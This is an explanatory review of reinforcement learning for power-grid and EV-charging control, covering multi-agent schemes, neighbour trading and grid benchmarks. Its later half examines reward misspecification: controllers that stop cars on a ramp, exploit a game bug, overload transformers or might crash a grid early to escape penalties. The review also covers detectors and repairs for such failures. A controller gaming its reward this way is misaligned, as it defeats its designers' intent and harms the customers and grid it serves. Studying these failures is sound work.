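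A controller for an electric car also needs readings of the energy still missing from the battery and the time until departure. A natural reward subtracts the cost of electricity and a penalty for any energy missing when the driver leaves. The choice of baseline again affects how good a controller looks. In the earlier car example, the default rule cost €0.20 and the optimal schedule €0.10, so a controller whose schedule cost €0.12 would save 40% compared with the default but still cost 20% more than the optimum. Marchesini and colleagues name SustainGym as a set of simulated tasks that includes car charging.

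In voltage control, the controller observes voltages around the local network and tries to keep them within their band. It can adjust batteries, the reactive power of solar inverters, and the transformer's tap, which changes the ratio between the transformer's input and output voltage. Reactive power flows back and forth without delivering net energy, but it raises or lowers the voltage. *EnEnv 1.0* (Bogucki, Lepak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called PowerGym in which one learned controller sets taps, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries. It also cites work by Pei and colleagues that divides the task between two agents, one for a solar inverter and one for a battery. Studies of voltage control have to model the network because voltage depends on it, whereas many studies of energy cost leave it out.

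### How several controllers train together

One controller can run all the devices, but its task grows quickly as devices are added. Deng and colleagues increased their microgrid from 5 devices to 120, and training took nearly 12 times as long. The advantage of their method over ordinary PPO peaked at just over 10% with 30 devices and then shrank. They attribute this to the growing number of possible states and actions, which spreads the training data more thinly. A central controller also needs every home's readings at every step. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead trains several controllers, or agents, that act in the same environment and affect one another's results.

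The simplest version uses independent learners. Each of the five homes has its own actor and critic, trained only on that home's readings and rewards. Each home treats the others as part of its environment, but that environment keeps changing because the other homes are learning too. Suppose that the overload penalty is 30p per kilowatt-hour and the homes share it equally. Early in training, the first home charges at 5 kW while the others are idle, and it earns 100p. Later, the others have also learned to charge. The first home takes the same action with the same readings on its own meter, but it now pays a 90p share of the penalty and earns only 10p. Its critic's earlier estimate was correct at the time but is now wrong. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, and it can make training unstable or leave the agents stuck with poor strategies.

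Central training with decentralised execution deals with this by giving the critic more information than the actors. In each training step, every home's actor chooses a charging power from its own readings, and the simulator applies all five choices and returns the rewards. A critic on the training computer then receives the readings of all five homes and, in some algorithms, their actions. It can therefore distinguish one home charging from all five charging, and no longer has to average 100p and 10p as if they came from the same situation. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust each actor. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each home runs its own actor without sending anything to the others.

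However, the central critic needs every agent's data during training. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026) point out in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* that this can include battery states, preferences and private costs. The critic's task also becomes harder as agents are added. Bogucki and colleagues note that the complexity of a joint value function grows exponentially with the number of agents. Value decomposition reduces this problem by building the group's value from a separate estimate for each agent. It suits teams with a common goal better than households that each want a lower bill.

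*A Hierarchical MARL-Based Approach for Coordinated Retail P2P Trading and Wholesale Market* (Wilk, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchical scheme in which an aggregator, placed above the households, learns what prices to announce and the households learn how to respond. Each household's critic receives that household's own readings and the aggregator's state and prices, but not the other households' individual readings, so its input stays the same size when more households join.

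| Scheme | Needed during training | Needed in operation | Effect of adding homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central controller | All readings | All readings at every step | One policy must handle a larger state and action |
| Independent learners | Own readings and rewards | Own readings | More simultaneous learners disturb each agent's training |
| Central training, decentralised execution | All agents' readings, sometimes their actions | Own readings | The central critic must handle more inputs |
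| Hierarchical scheme of Wilk and colleagues | Own readings, aggregator's state and prices | The same, plus bids sent to the market | The aggregator handles more bids, but each household's critic stays the same size |

### Trading between neighbours

In peer-to-peer trading, customers with spare electricity sell it to neighbours who are short, usually through an automated auction. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon P2P Energy Trading among Self-Interested Microgrids* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates four microgrids that buy most of their electricity a day ahead and trade hourly to make up for forecast errors. Each microgrid observes its stored energy, a summary of supply and demand in the market, and a window of forecasts and prices extending six hours ahead. It then chooses a bid price, a quantity and how much of its battery it will fill. Its reward is its own trading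 profit.

The auction ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest offer up. It matches the first buyer with the first seller at the midpoint of their prices if the bid is at least as high as the offer. A buyer bidding 20 and a seller asking 10 would trade at 15. Anyone still short must buy emergency electricity from the main grid at a high price, and anyone with electricity left over sells it to the grid at a low price.

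Ren and colleagues trained the microgrids with a central critic and compared them with independent PPO learners. The independent learners improved quickly at first but then levelled off at a lower reward, while the microgrids with the central critic reached the highest reward within about 1,000 episodes. This is direct evidence that sharing information in training can help, though for only four agents.

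In the paper's headline result, the four microgrids lost an average of $123.81 a day in total over 960 test days under this auction, and $185.53 under an alternative with the same learning method. The paper reports this as a 50% improvement, but measured in the usual way, as a share of the alternative's loss, the reduction is 33%. Emergency purchases fell by 11% by the same measure. The paper treats this as a cut in carbon emissions, but because the reward contains no carbon term, that claim rests on the assumption that emergency electricity comes mostly from high-carbon generators.

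The comparison shows that auction rules matter to learning traders, but it gives no estimate of what learning adds, because all the results come from learned bidders. The same group's companion paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Joint Design of Low-Carbon P2P Market and Bidding Strategy* (2026), changes the ranking so that, when the community has a surplus, buyers willing to take more energy can move ahead of those who bid a higher price. Both papers leave out power flow, so trades in the simulations always succeed physically, whatever the state of the line between buyer and seller.

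Wilk and colleagues connect this kind of local auction to the wholesale market. Their study has four prosumers, customers who can produce electricity as well as consume it, and one aggregator. The process runs as follows for each hour of a simulated day:

1. The aggregator announces the prices at which it will buy and sell whatever the local auction leaves over. It can set them up to 50% below and above the wholesale price.
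2. Each prosumer submits a bid. It observes the aggregator's prices, its own quantity, its average trading price and payoff, and the community's total surplus or deficit.
3. The auction matches bids and offers at midpoint prices.
4. The aggregator trades the remainder on the wholesale market, or with the utility if its wholesale bid fails, in which case it owes the prosumers a penalty.

A prosumer's reward is what it gains by trading locally instead of with the aggregator, minus a penalty for energy left unsold or unbought because of an uncompetitive price. The aggregator's reward is its profit. The aggregator learns with PPO, and the prosumers learn with a variant of multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method. Training lasted 60,000 hourly steps, or 2,500 simulated days. One test case used 2023 wholesale prices from PJM, a large market in the eastern United States,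 with days drawn at random from the year. Wilk and colleagues do not report how many random seeds they used.

The simulations compared the scheme with a conventional central critic and with two sets of rules, one in which everybody trades only with the aggregator and one in which prosumers trade with each other at a single uniform price. The table below gives the results in dollars for the case with two fixed buyers and two fixed sellers. The last row was calculated by adding the other two.

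| | Aggregator only | Uniform local price | Central critic | Hierarchical scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prosumers together | −4.72 | −3.74 | −3.78 | −3.79 |
| Aggregator | 2.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Everyone together | −2.53 | −2.52 | −2.53 | −2.52 |

The total is practically the same in every column because the prosumers' quantities come from the data, and prosumers learn to choose only their prices. The timing of battery charging and loads doesn't change, so the community needs the same electricity from the wholesale market under every method, and learning can only change who gets the money. The PJM case has the same pattern, with a combined cost of $0.20 or $0.21 under all four methods.

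In the first case, prosumers do at least as well under the uniform-price rule as under the hierarchical scheme, and in a larger case with ten prosumers they do better. Their combined reward there was 9.90 under the rule, 5.52 under the hierarchical scheme and 5.29 with the central critic. Wilk and colleagues attribute the lower reward to limited data sharing and the variety of prices that the agents bid, and they present it as a reasonable trade-off for privacy. But the uniform-price rule needs no training and no exchange of strategies, so a community would need some other reason to prefer the learned version. The study also does not model limits on lines or transformers. A later section covers how learning agents may bid strategically against each other.

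### Cooperation through shared signals

Direct negotiation between neighbours scales badly. Five homes form 10 pairs, but a thousand form 499,500. Salazar-Peña and colleagues propose that agents coordinate without exchanging messages, which they call implicit cooperation. The idea comes from stigmergy, in which individuals respond to traces that others' actions leave in a shared environment, as ants do with scent trails.

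In their local electricity market, the traces are system-wide indicators such as grid congestion, total benefit to participants, and reputation scores. Each agent receives these indicators alongside its own readings, and the reward also depends on them. An agent that observes rising congestion can therefore learn to trade less across the busy part of the network, even though it has no access to its neighbours' batteries or bids.

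Salazar-Peña and colleagues simulated a standard 34-node test system and tested all nine combinations of three training schemes and three algorithms. The schemes were fully central training and execution, central training with decentralised execution, and fully decentralised training and execution. The algorithms were PPO, an asynchronous version of PPO, and soft actor-critic.

Asynchronous PPO did best among the fully decentralised combinations, with a coordination score 91.7% of the fully central benchmark's. The central version allocated electricity more efficiently, but the decentralised agents produced a steadier load. The variance of the grid balance, the difference between local supply and demand, was 31% lower than under central training with decentralised execution. The agents also formed stable groups that traded with nearby partners, which reduced their congestion penalties.

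Soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration, did well with central training but failed without it. Salazar-Peña and colleagues attribute the failure to that bonus, which is plausible because each agent's deliberate variation makes the environment less predictable for the others.

These results are encouraging for the idea that households could keep their data at home, but both headline figures have limits. The 91.7% is relative to one of the three learning schemes, so it reflects what the agents lose by decentralising, and their distance from the best possible schedule could be larger. Lower variance does not necessarily mean better balance. A neighbourhood that imports exactly 10 kW every hour has zero variance but is never in balance, and the decentralised agents did lean towards imports. A steady import is easier for a network operator to plan for,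 but the neighbourhood relies more on outside supply.

The scheme also needs more infrastructure than its name suggests, because somebody has to measure congestion, calculate the indicators and send them to every home. It still requires much less data than a central controller would collect.

### A benchmark for batteries on a network

Studies use different grids, prices and rules, so their percentages cannot be ranked. A benchmark gives every method the same task, so the results can be compared. EnEnv 1.0, by Bogucki and colleagues, is a benchmark for batteries spread across a grid. It adapts three standard test networks with 33, 89 and 200 nodes and places 4, 11 and 37 batteries on them, respectively. The weather data cover Germany, and the demand data come from European locations.

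Each battery has its own agent, which observes conditions in its region, totals for the whole grid, and forecasts of load, wind and sunshine. Every hour, the agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 that sets how much energy the battery releases or absorbs. The simulator then calculates the flow of power through every line. All the agents receive the same reward, which is the negative of the sum of three losses: energy lost inside the batteries, energy lost in the lines, and a charge for exchanging energy with the outside grid. Energy sold to the outside grid earns half the price of energy bought from it. The benchmark spreads this difference evenly over purchases and sales, so importing or exporting 100 kWh counts as a loss of 25 kWh.

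This makes the physical network part of the problem, which the trading studies by Ren and Wilk leave out. A battery that absorbs solar power next door saves more than one at the far end of a long line. The shared reward also makes learning harder. With 37 batteries, each agent has only a small effect on the total and must detect it among the changes caused by the other 36.

Bogucki and colleagues are less clear about how EnEnv handles limits. They list a permitted voltage range and a maximum current for each line, and state that the power-flow calculation satisfies them. But an ordinary power-flow calculation only calculates the voltages and currents that result from the batteries' actions. It does not change an action that leads to an overload, and the reward has no term for one. A controller that scores well on EnEnv's reward would therefore still need a separate check that voltages and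 currents stayed within their limits.

### Switching the network's connections

RL2Grid, a benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, provides the clearest test of whether standard algorithms can keep a network running. It covers the high-voltage transmission grids that connect power stations and cities, a different level of the system from the transformer in the five-home example. The team includes staff from the grid operators RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany).

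The controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month, in steps of five minutes. Lines go out for planned maintenance, and in some versions others fail at random, as they might in a storm. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it, which shifts its power to other lines. The run ends if the grid can no longer meet demand or breaks into separate pieces.

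The controller observes the generators' output, the demand, and the load and status of each line. It can respond by switching or by redispatch. Switching changes which lines, generators and customers connect to each other inside a substation. It costs almost nothing, but a substation with seven connected elements has 55 possible switching actions, and a larger one can have over 65,000. Redispatch changes how much the generators produce, which involves fewer choices but costs money. The reward combines weighted terms for keeping the grid running for another time step, for spare capacity on the lines, and for cost.

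Marchesini and colleagues made the switching tasks easier by ranking the actions in advance by how long they kept the grid running in simulations, which took 72 hours of computing. At the easiest level, the controller can choose only from the best actions, of which there are 50 on the smallest grid. They also added two rules based on what human operators do. Under the idle rule, the learned controller acts only when at least one line reaches 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule does the same but also returns the grid step by step to its original layout once the danger has passed.

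The following table gives the survival rate for PPO, averaged over five training runs. A rate of 1 means the grid ran for the whole month.

| Grid | Switching, PPO alone | Switching with idle rule | Switching with recovery rule | Redispatch, PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
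| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the smallest grid, PPO with the idle rule almost solved the task. On the largest grid with random failures, the best result in the table was 0.28, or about eight days of operation before collapse. The other algorithms depended even more on the rules. On the smallest grid, adding the idle rule increased survival from 7% to 86% of the month for a deep Q-network and from 17% to 56% for soft actor-critic. On the three larger grids, no algorithm survived for more than 29% of the month in any version.

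Much of the improvement comes from having the learned controller make fewer decisions. A healthy grid needs no action most of the time, and an algorithm that must choose among dozens of switching actions every five minutes has many chances to do harm. This supports using a simple rule in normal conditions and the learned controller in the rare difficult ones.

The scores are a starting point for research, not an upper limit on what learning can do. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms, stopped each run after 48 hours of computing, and trained the versions with rules for fewer steps because checking the rules takes time. The task is easier than real operation in some respects. The demand and generation data are synthetic, real transmission systems can have thousands of nodes, and real operators must keep the grid able to withstand the loss of any single component, whereas the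 benchmark only samples failures at random. The task is harder in one respect, because real operators would intervene before a line overheated rather than let it disconnect.

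## Simulations in which the reward is wrong

Most of the simulations described so far score a controller on roughly the same quantities that make up its reward, so they cannot reveal a misspecified reward. To detect one, researchers have to train a controller on one reward and evaluate it on another.

### A controlled experiment outside the power grid

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically studied wrong rewards in four simulated tasks, none of which involves a power grid. For each task, they wrote down a true reward and then trained controllers on altered versions of it, nine in total across the four tasks. In the traffic task, the controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID-19 task, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules in a model of Austin, Texas. The other two tasks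 are dosing insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

They sort the errors into three kinds. Misweighting includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, as when the five-home reward charges 30p for an overload that does 60p of damage. An ontological error replaces one quantity with another meant to capture the same thing, such as average speed in place of journey time. A scope error measures a quantity over too small an area or period.

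| Task | Proxy reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the on-ramp | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
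| COVID-19 | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes, without a sudden drop |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or too little of it. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that grid designers should choose what the reward measures at least as carefully as they choose the weights.

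The main experiment varied the controllers' capability by changing the number of parameters in their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks tended to collect more proxy reward and less true reward. Pan and colleagues also tested longer training, more precise actions and better information. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so a proxy that looks harmless in the table can still do harm. Letting the cars choose their acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More random testing for COVID-19, which gave the controller better information, reduced the true reward slightly.

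The sudden drops came from changes in strategy. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size instead stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp, as in Laidlaw's traffic example. Tests on small networks alone would not have revealed this. A battery controller could change in the same way. A small network that ignores the spread would charge within the transformer's rating every day, while a larger one that can identify the 50p days would overload the transformer on those days.

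Most of these proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even in cases with reward hacking, so they did not look bad beforehand. Average speed in the on-ramp task was the only proxy with a negative correlation.

Some of the failures depend on what counts as the true reward. The larger insulin controllers reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they count as failures because Pan and colleagues took cost as the true reward, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. The larger COVID-19 controllers kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. They failed only because the true reward also penalised the political harm of imposing rules before people could see a reason for them. A grid has the same ambiguity whenever households and the network operator want different things.

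Later work supports the main finding but suggests that sudden drops are less typical. As described earlier, Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward peak and then fall in 19.3% of their random environments. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15 games, robot simulations and purpose-built tasks; again, none involved a power grid. Hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. These figures describe changes during training, whereas Pan's drops appear when controllers of different sizes are compared, so the two results are compatible. In controlled tests, hacking depended most on how closely the reward matched the true objective. More frequent rewards also reduced hacking, while more complicated reward formulas increased it slightly.

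### Costs missing from an energy reward

The closest equivalent for energy is a car-charging simulation by Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*. A workplace car park has 25 chargers behind one transformer, and the cars can also discharge into the grid. One controller, trained with soft actor-critic, sets the power of every charger each 15 minutes for a day. Its reward in each step is

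R = −50 × (kWh discharged) − 5 × (kg of CO₂ emitted) − 50 × max(0, 0.8 − S)

where S is driver satisfaction, the average ratio of a car's charge to the charge its driver wants. Ou and colleagues removed one term at a time, trained a controller on what was left, and recorded how its behaviour changed.

Battery wear is the most obvious cost that a reward might leave out. Suppose wear costs 25p for each kilowatt-hour stored and the spread is 20p. Each kilowatt-hour stored then loses 5p, but if the reward leaves out wear, it is 20p, so the controller uses the battery every day. Wear can matter this much, since the best fixed rule in Salaorni's household simulation was never to use the battery.

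The car-charging reward has no wear term, but its penalty on discharging serves a similar purpose. Without that penalty, discharge rose from 93 to 366 kWh a day in the scenario where wind and solar are sized to supply half of the charging energy. The observed increase is in the expected direction, but its size is uncertain because the main results for the same scenario give 332 kWh with the penalty in place.

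The reward also has no term for the load on the transformer. Overload stayed below 7 kWh in the main results, whereas charging every car at full power on arrival caused 961 kWh of overload in the scenario without renewables. But in the half-renewable scenario, where the main result was 4 kWh, Ou and colleagues recorded overloads of 89 kWh at low charging demand and 181 kWh at high demand. Because the reward doesn't penalise overload, the low overload in the main results may be due more to the other reward terms and the test conditions than to anything the controller learned about the transformer.

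### Wrong weights

If the reward penalises unmet charging needs too lightly, a controller can save money or carbon by leaving cars uncharged. When Ou and colleagues set the weight on satisfaction to zero, satisfaction fell from 54% to 29% in the scenario with 50% solar. Removing this term often cut emissions too. With 25% of the energy from wind and solar, reducing the carbon weight from 5 to 1 raised emissions from 25 to 49 kg, about as much as removing the carbon term.

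Even with the full reward, satisfaction was only 49% to 56%, far below the 80% at which the penalty stops. This is partly because the satisfaction and discharge terms use different units. Both have a weight of 50, which was meant to put them on the same scale, but satisfaction is a fraction and discharge is in kilowatt-hours. Letting satisfaction fall from 80% to zero therefore adds a penalty of 40 points in a step, less than the penalty for discharging a single kilowatt-hour.

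Still, the low satisfaction is probably not reward hacking. In the scenario without renewables, the controller discharged 330 kWh, which carries a penalty of about 16,500 points under the published formula. A controller that did nothing all day would lose at most 40 points in each of 96 steps, or 3,840 points. The trained controller was therefore far from the best policy even under its own reward, which suggests incomplete training or a difference between the published formula and the code.

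In that scenario, a simple rule of charging each car as late as possible emitted 65 kg of CO₂ with 84% satisfaction, compared with 68 kg and 56% for the learned controller. But the rule overloaded the transformer by 126 kWh, while the learned controller overloaded it by less than 1 kWh.

In *Towards Affordable Energy*, Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward with the wrong weights could raise a utility's revenue at its customers' expense. In their simulator, DR-Gym, the utility offers households a credit of up to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to use less electricity when wholesale prices are high. The reward adds the utility's weighted revenue and subtracts weighted terms for consumer cost, grid stress and, optionally, the risk of very high bills. They recommend weighting consumer cost at least as heavily as revenue.

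In the formulas, equal weights are the dividing line because, at a given level of demand, each dollar of credit moves one dollar from the utility to households. With consumer cost weighted at 0.5 and revenue at 0.3, as in their experiments, that transfer adds 0.2 to the reward before scaling. With the weights swapped, it subtracts 0.2, so the controller offers a credit only if the resulting drop in demand is worth more than that loss. They did not report training a controller with the weights swapped, so this is a designer's warning rather than an experimental result. Their reward also omits discomfort, so a household that turns off its air conditioning in a heatwave counts only as a saving.

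The shape of a penalty matters too. In the five-home example, full charging causes a 15 kWh overload, for which the penalty of 30p per kilowatt-hour comes to 450p. A squared penalty of 2p × (overload)² also comes to 450p there but is much smaller for small overloads, so a designer who compared the two only at full charging would wrongly think them equally strict. On an ordinary day with a 20p spread, the first penalty prevents any overload, while the squared one makes an overload of 5 kWh the best choice. On a 50p day, the best overload is the full 15 kWh under the first penalty and 12.5 kWh under the squared one.

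### Episodes that end at the wrong time

Training usually runs in episodes of fixed length, such as one day. Suppose each episode starts with a full 5 kWh battery and ends at midnight. Selling the stored energy in the evening at 8p per kilowatt-hour earns 40p. Refilling the battery at 10p per kilowatt-hour costs 50p, but this happens after midnight, so the reward doesn't include it. The controller empties the battery and scores 40p on a trade that loses 10p. The designer can remove this error by subtracting the cost of replacing any energy missing at the end of the episode from the reward, or by carrying the battery's state over into the next episode.

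Evidence of this error in published energy studies is indirect. The simulation by Ou and colleagues covers one day, and the cars arrive with energy already in their batteries. In four of the five scenarios, the chargers took out more energy than they put in. With 50% wind, for example, they took out 389 kWh and put in 356 kWh. If the two totals are comparable, the cars as a group left with less energy than they brought. A satisfaction score of around 50% may then mostly reflect how full the batteries were on arrival. However, this reward penalised discharging, so the short episode cannot be the whole explanation.

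A controller may also be able to end the episode itself. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) trained controllers to rearrange the connections of a simulated grid with five substations. The simulator ends the episode if the grid blacks out. They warn that if the reward is negative at most steps, a controller might learn to crash the grid early to avoid further negative rewards.

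For example, suppose the agent loses 1 point at every five-minute step and the discount factor is 0.99. Running the grid indefinitely then loses a discounted total of 100 points, so an immediate blackout scores better if its penalty is below 100. The failure scores of −1, −200 and −300 that different teams have used can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on the other rewards.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the reward between 0 and 1. Illegal or erroneous actions receive 0, and for other actions the reward normally equals the share of generated power that reaches customers. They did not test their warning about negative rewards by training a controller on them to see whether it would cause a blackout.

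### Faulty simulators and misleading measurements

A simulator may allow something that real equipment cannot do. For example, if a simulated battery has no losses, a controller can buy a kilowatt-hour at 20p and sell it at 21p for a profit of 1p. A real battery that loses 10% in charging and another 10% in discharging delivers only 0.81 kWh, so the same trade loses about 3p. A controller trained in this simulator would trade far too often with a real battery.

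The clearest observed case comes from the game Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some controllers collected a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

A simulation can also model customers' behaviour wrongly. In the formula printed by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, households become less likely to accept a credit as it gets larger. A controller trained on such customers would learn that large credits are wasted. The formula may only be misprinted, because it gives an average acceptance rate of at most 35% for a 5-cent credit, while the rate given in the text is about 65%.

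A measurement can be misleading in a similar way. Ou and colleagues report carbon intensity, calculated as total emissions divided by the energy charged. Without renewables, it is 199 g of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour. But the controller charged 341 kWh and discharged 330 kWh, so the cars gained only about 10 kWh. Emissions were roughly 6.5 kg per kilowatt-hour gained, although this figure gives the exported electricity no credit for replacing other generation. Moving energy in and out of the batteries increases the amount charged without bringing any car closer to full. Carbon intensity was not part of the reward, so this is a distorted measurement rather than reward hacking. However, a controller rewarded for low carbon intensity would have an incentive to cycle the batteries.

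The study's headline claim, that the learned controller cut emissions by up to 87% compared with uncontrolled charging, also depends on which scenarios are compared. When both methods were compared in the same scenario, the largest cut was 53%. With 50% wind, the learned controller emitted more than uncontrolled charging, 8.5 kg against 0.03 kg. The 87% matches the drop in the learned controller's own emissions from the scenario without renewables to the one with 50% wind, so it appears to reflect the added wind power.

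### Several rewards for one battery

In *Optimizing Battery Storage Systems in Energy Microgrids*, Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues compared rewards for controlling a 10 MWh battery at a transport hub in Lazio, Italy, which has a large solar plant. The battery can store solar energy and supply the hub, but it cannot trade with the national grid. The researchers trained controllers with PPO on the same data and settings, changing only the reward.

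One reward was the hub's earnings plus the money it saved on purchases by using its own solar power. Another, the battery-usage reward, did not include money and was meant to encourage charging and discharging at favourable times, given that day's prices. Two more combined these rewards, one multiplying the battery-usage part by 100 and the other by 1,000. The right-hand column below was calculated from the reported amounts.

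| Reward used in training | Reported "earning" | Difference from no battery |
|---|---|---|
| No battery (baseline) | €5,723,786 | |
| Earnings and avoided purchases | €5,762,898 | +0.7% |
| Battery usage | €5,628,387 | −1.7% |
| Combined, usage × 100 | €5,733,438 | +0.2% |
| Combined, usage × 1,000 | €5,744,919 | +0.4% |

Ghione and colleagues conclude that the battery-usage reward was the best and the only one to beat the baseline. That reward has the lowest amount in the table, so the conclusion holds only if the column records a cost. If it does, the controller trained on battery usage saved the most, even though its reward had no monetary term.

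They observed that the controller hardly used the battery, and they suggest that the earnings reward steered it towards selling solar power instead of storing it. The printed formula would have this effect because it adds the cost of purchases where one would expect it to be subtracted. The cost of purchases and the value of avoided purchases then always sum to the hub's whole demand times the price, whatever the battery does. The controller can therefore change its reward only through revenue from sales, which storing solar power usually reduces.

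If the code uses the same signs, this is an observed case of a misspecified reward producing the behaviour it encourages. If the code enters costs as negative numbers, the reward instead counts each avoided purchase twice, which would encourage use of the battery, so weak training would be a better explanation. Ghione and colleagues note that they trained for only 515 episodes, and that the larger numbers in the earnings rewards may have made learning less stable. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of reward affects what a controller learns in limited time, but not which reward would be best after full training.

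### Detecting a bad reward

The most direct check on a reward is to log the outcomes that matter separately from it. For the five homes, these are the transformer's peak load, the energy passing through each battery and each household's bill. On a 50p day, the reward is 800p, its highest value, while the logged peak load is 35 kW on a 20 kW transformer. The car-charging experiments are informative because they recorded satisfaction, discharge and overload separately.

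The log helps only if the test includes the conditions in which the reward fails. If 50p days occur one day in a hundred, a test on 30 randomly chosen days has a 74% chance of including none, so designers have to create rare conditions deliberately. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues can make price spikes more frequent in their simulator to imitate Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when Texas wholesale prices stayed at the cap of $9 per kilowatt-hour for more than 72 hours. An overload penalty of 30 cents is more than enough on an ordinary day but would have almost no effect at such prices.

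If nobody can measure the true reward, a detector can look for unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues turned this task into a test called Polynomaly. The detector receives a new policy and a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the new policy and, at regular intervals, calculates the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation. It then combines these distances into one score.

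The measure of success was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. Across five traffic and COVID-19 tasks, three detectors achieved between 45% and 89%. Each fell below 60% on at least one task, and none was best on all of them. The samples were small. The COVID-19 task had 13 policies, six of them bad, so its worst result of 45% means that the detector ranked 19 of 42 pairs correctly. A more basic limitation is that a controller that improves on the trusted policy must behave differently from it. On the five-home street, a detector with never charging as its trusted policy would flag sensible charging as well as overloads.

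Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 training episodes that experts had labelled. The combined detector found 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. With a stricter threshold, 85% to 90% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 65% to 70% of the hacking. The two most useful detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one, so they work only if somebody is already measuring the true objective. The paper gives two different values, 0.808 and 0.863, for one of the combined detector's overall scores, so its exact figures may not be reliable.

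The share of false alarms would probably be higher on a grid. Hacking occurred in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, and some of the tasks were designed to provoke it. Based on the figures above, the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of the normal episodes. If hacking occurred on only 1% of days, then in 1,000 days the detectors would catch eight of the ten hacked days but also raise about 60 false alarms. Roughly seven in eight alarms would then be false, and an operator might soon start ignoring them.

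### Repairing the reward

Shihab and colleagues also tested ways to reduce hacking. Rebalancing the weights reduced it by 32.4% and lowered performance by 3.2%. Adversarial training was the most effective single method, reducing hacking by 47.8% and lowering performance by 8.4%. A combined approach reduced hacking by 54.6% and lowered performance by 9.1%, so nearly half of the hacking remained. They expect worse results in real use, where conditions change and controllers may learn to evade the detectors.

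Another approach is to give less weight to rewards that seem unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimates from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree about an action. The method also measures how much simulated human raters disagree about the reward, and it gives the reward less weight as disagreement increases. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in small artificial worlds made of squares. Singha also tested the method on simulated robots, but not on power grids.

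The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates or the raters disagree. This could help with rare conditions, since a controller trained on very few 50p days should have uncertain estimates for them. It would not help with an error that all the estimates or raters share. Suppose the reward formula sets the overload penalty at 30p per kilowatt-hour, but the real damage is 60p. After enough training on 50p days, every estimate will agree that full charging earns 800p, so no disagreement will reveal the error. The method would also miss battery wear if every rater overlooked it.

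### Why there are so few reports from grid control

Direct reports of reward hacking in grid control are rare. Ou and colleagues deliberately removed terms from the reward, and whether the transport hub is a case of reward hacking depends on the plus and minus signs in a printed formula. The warnings about early blackouts and utility revenue concern behaviour that their authors did not test.

One possible reason is that harmful hacking is uncommon. Four of the nine proxies in Pan's experiment did no harm as networks grew, and Skalse and colleagues judged in 2022 that some care had usually been enough to avoid the problem. Grid researchers also often work with easily measured quantities, such as cost and power, where a serious failure may be obvious.

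Two studies provide more direct evidence that designers repair rewards before they publish. Ou and colleagues tried several sets of weights and kept the most balanced one. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues ruled out mostly negative rewards at the design stage. A designer who sees a controller leave cars uncharged will normally raise a weight in the reward and train again, and the published paper then describes only the final reward.

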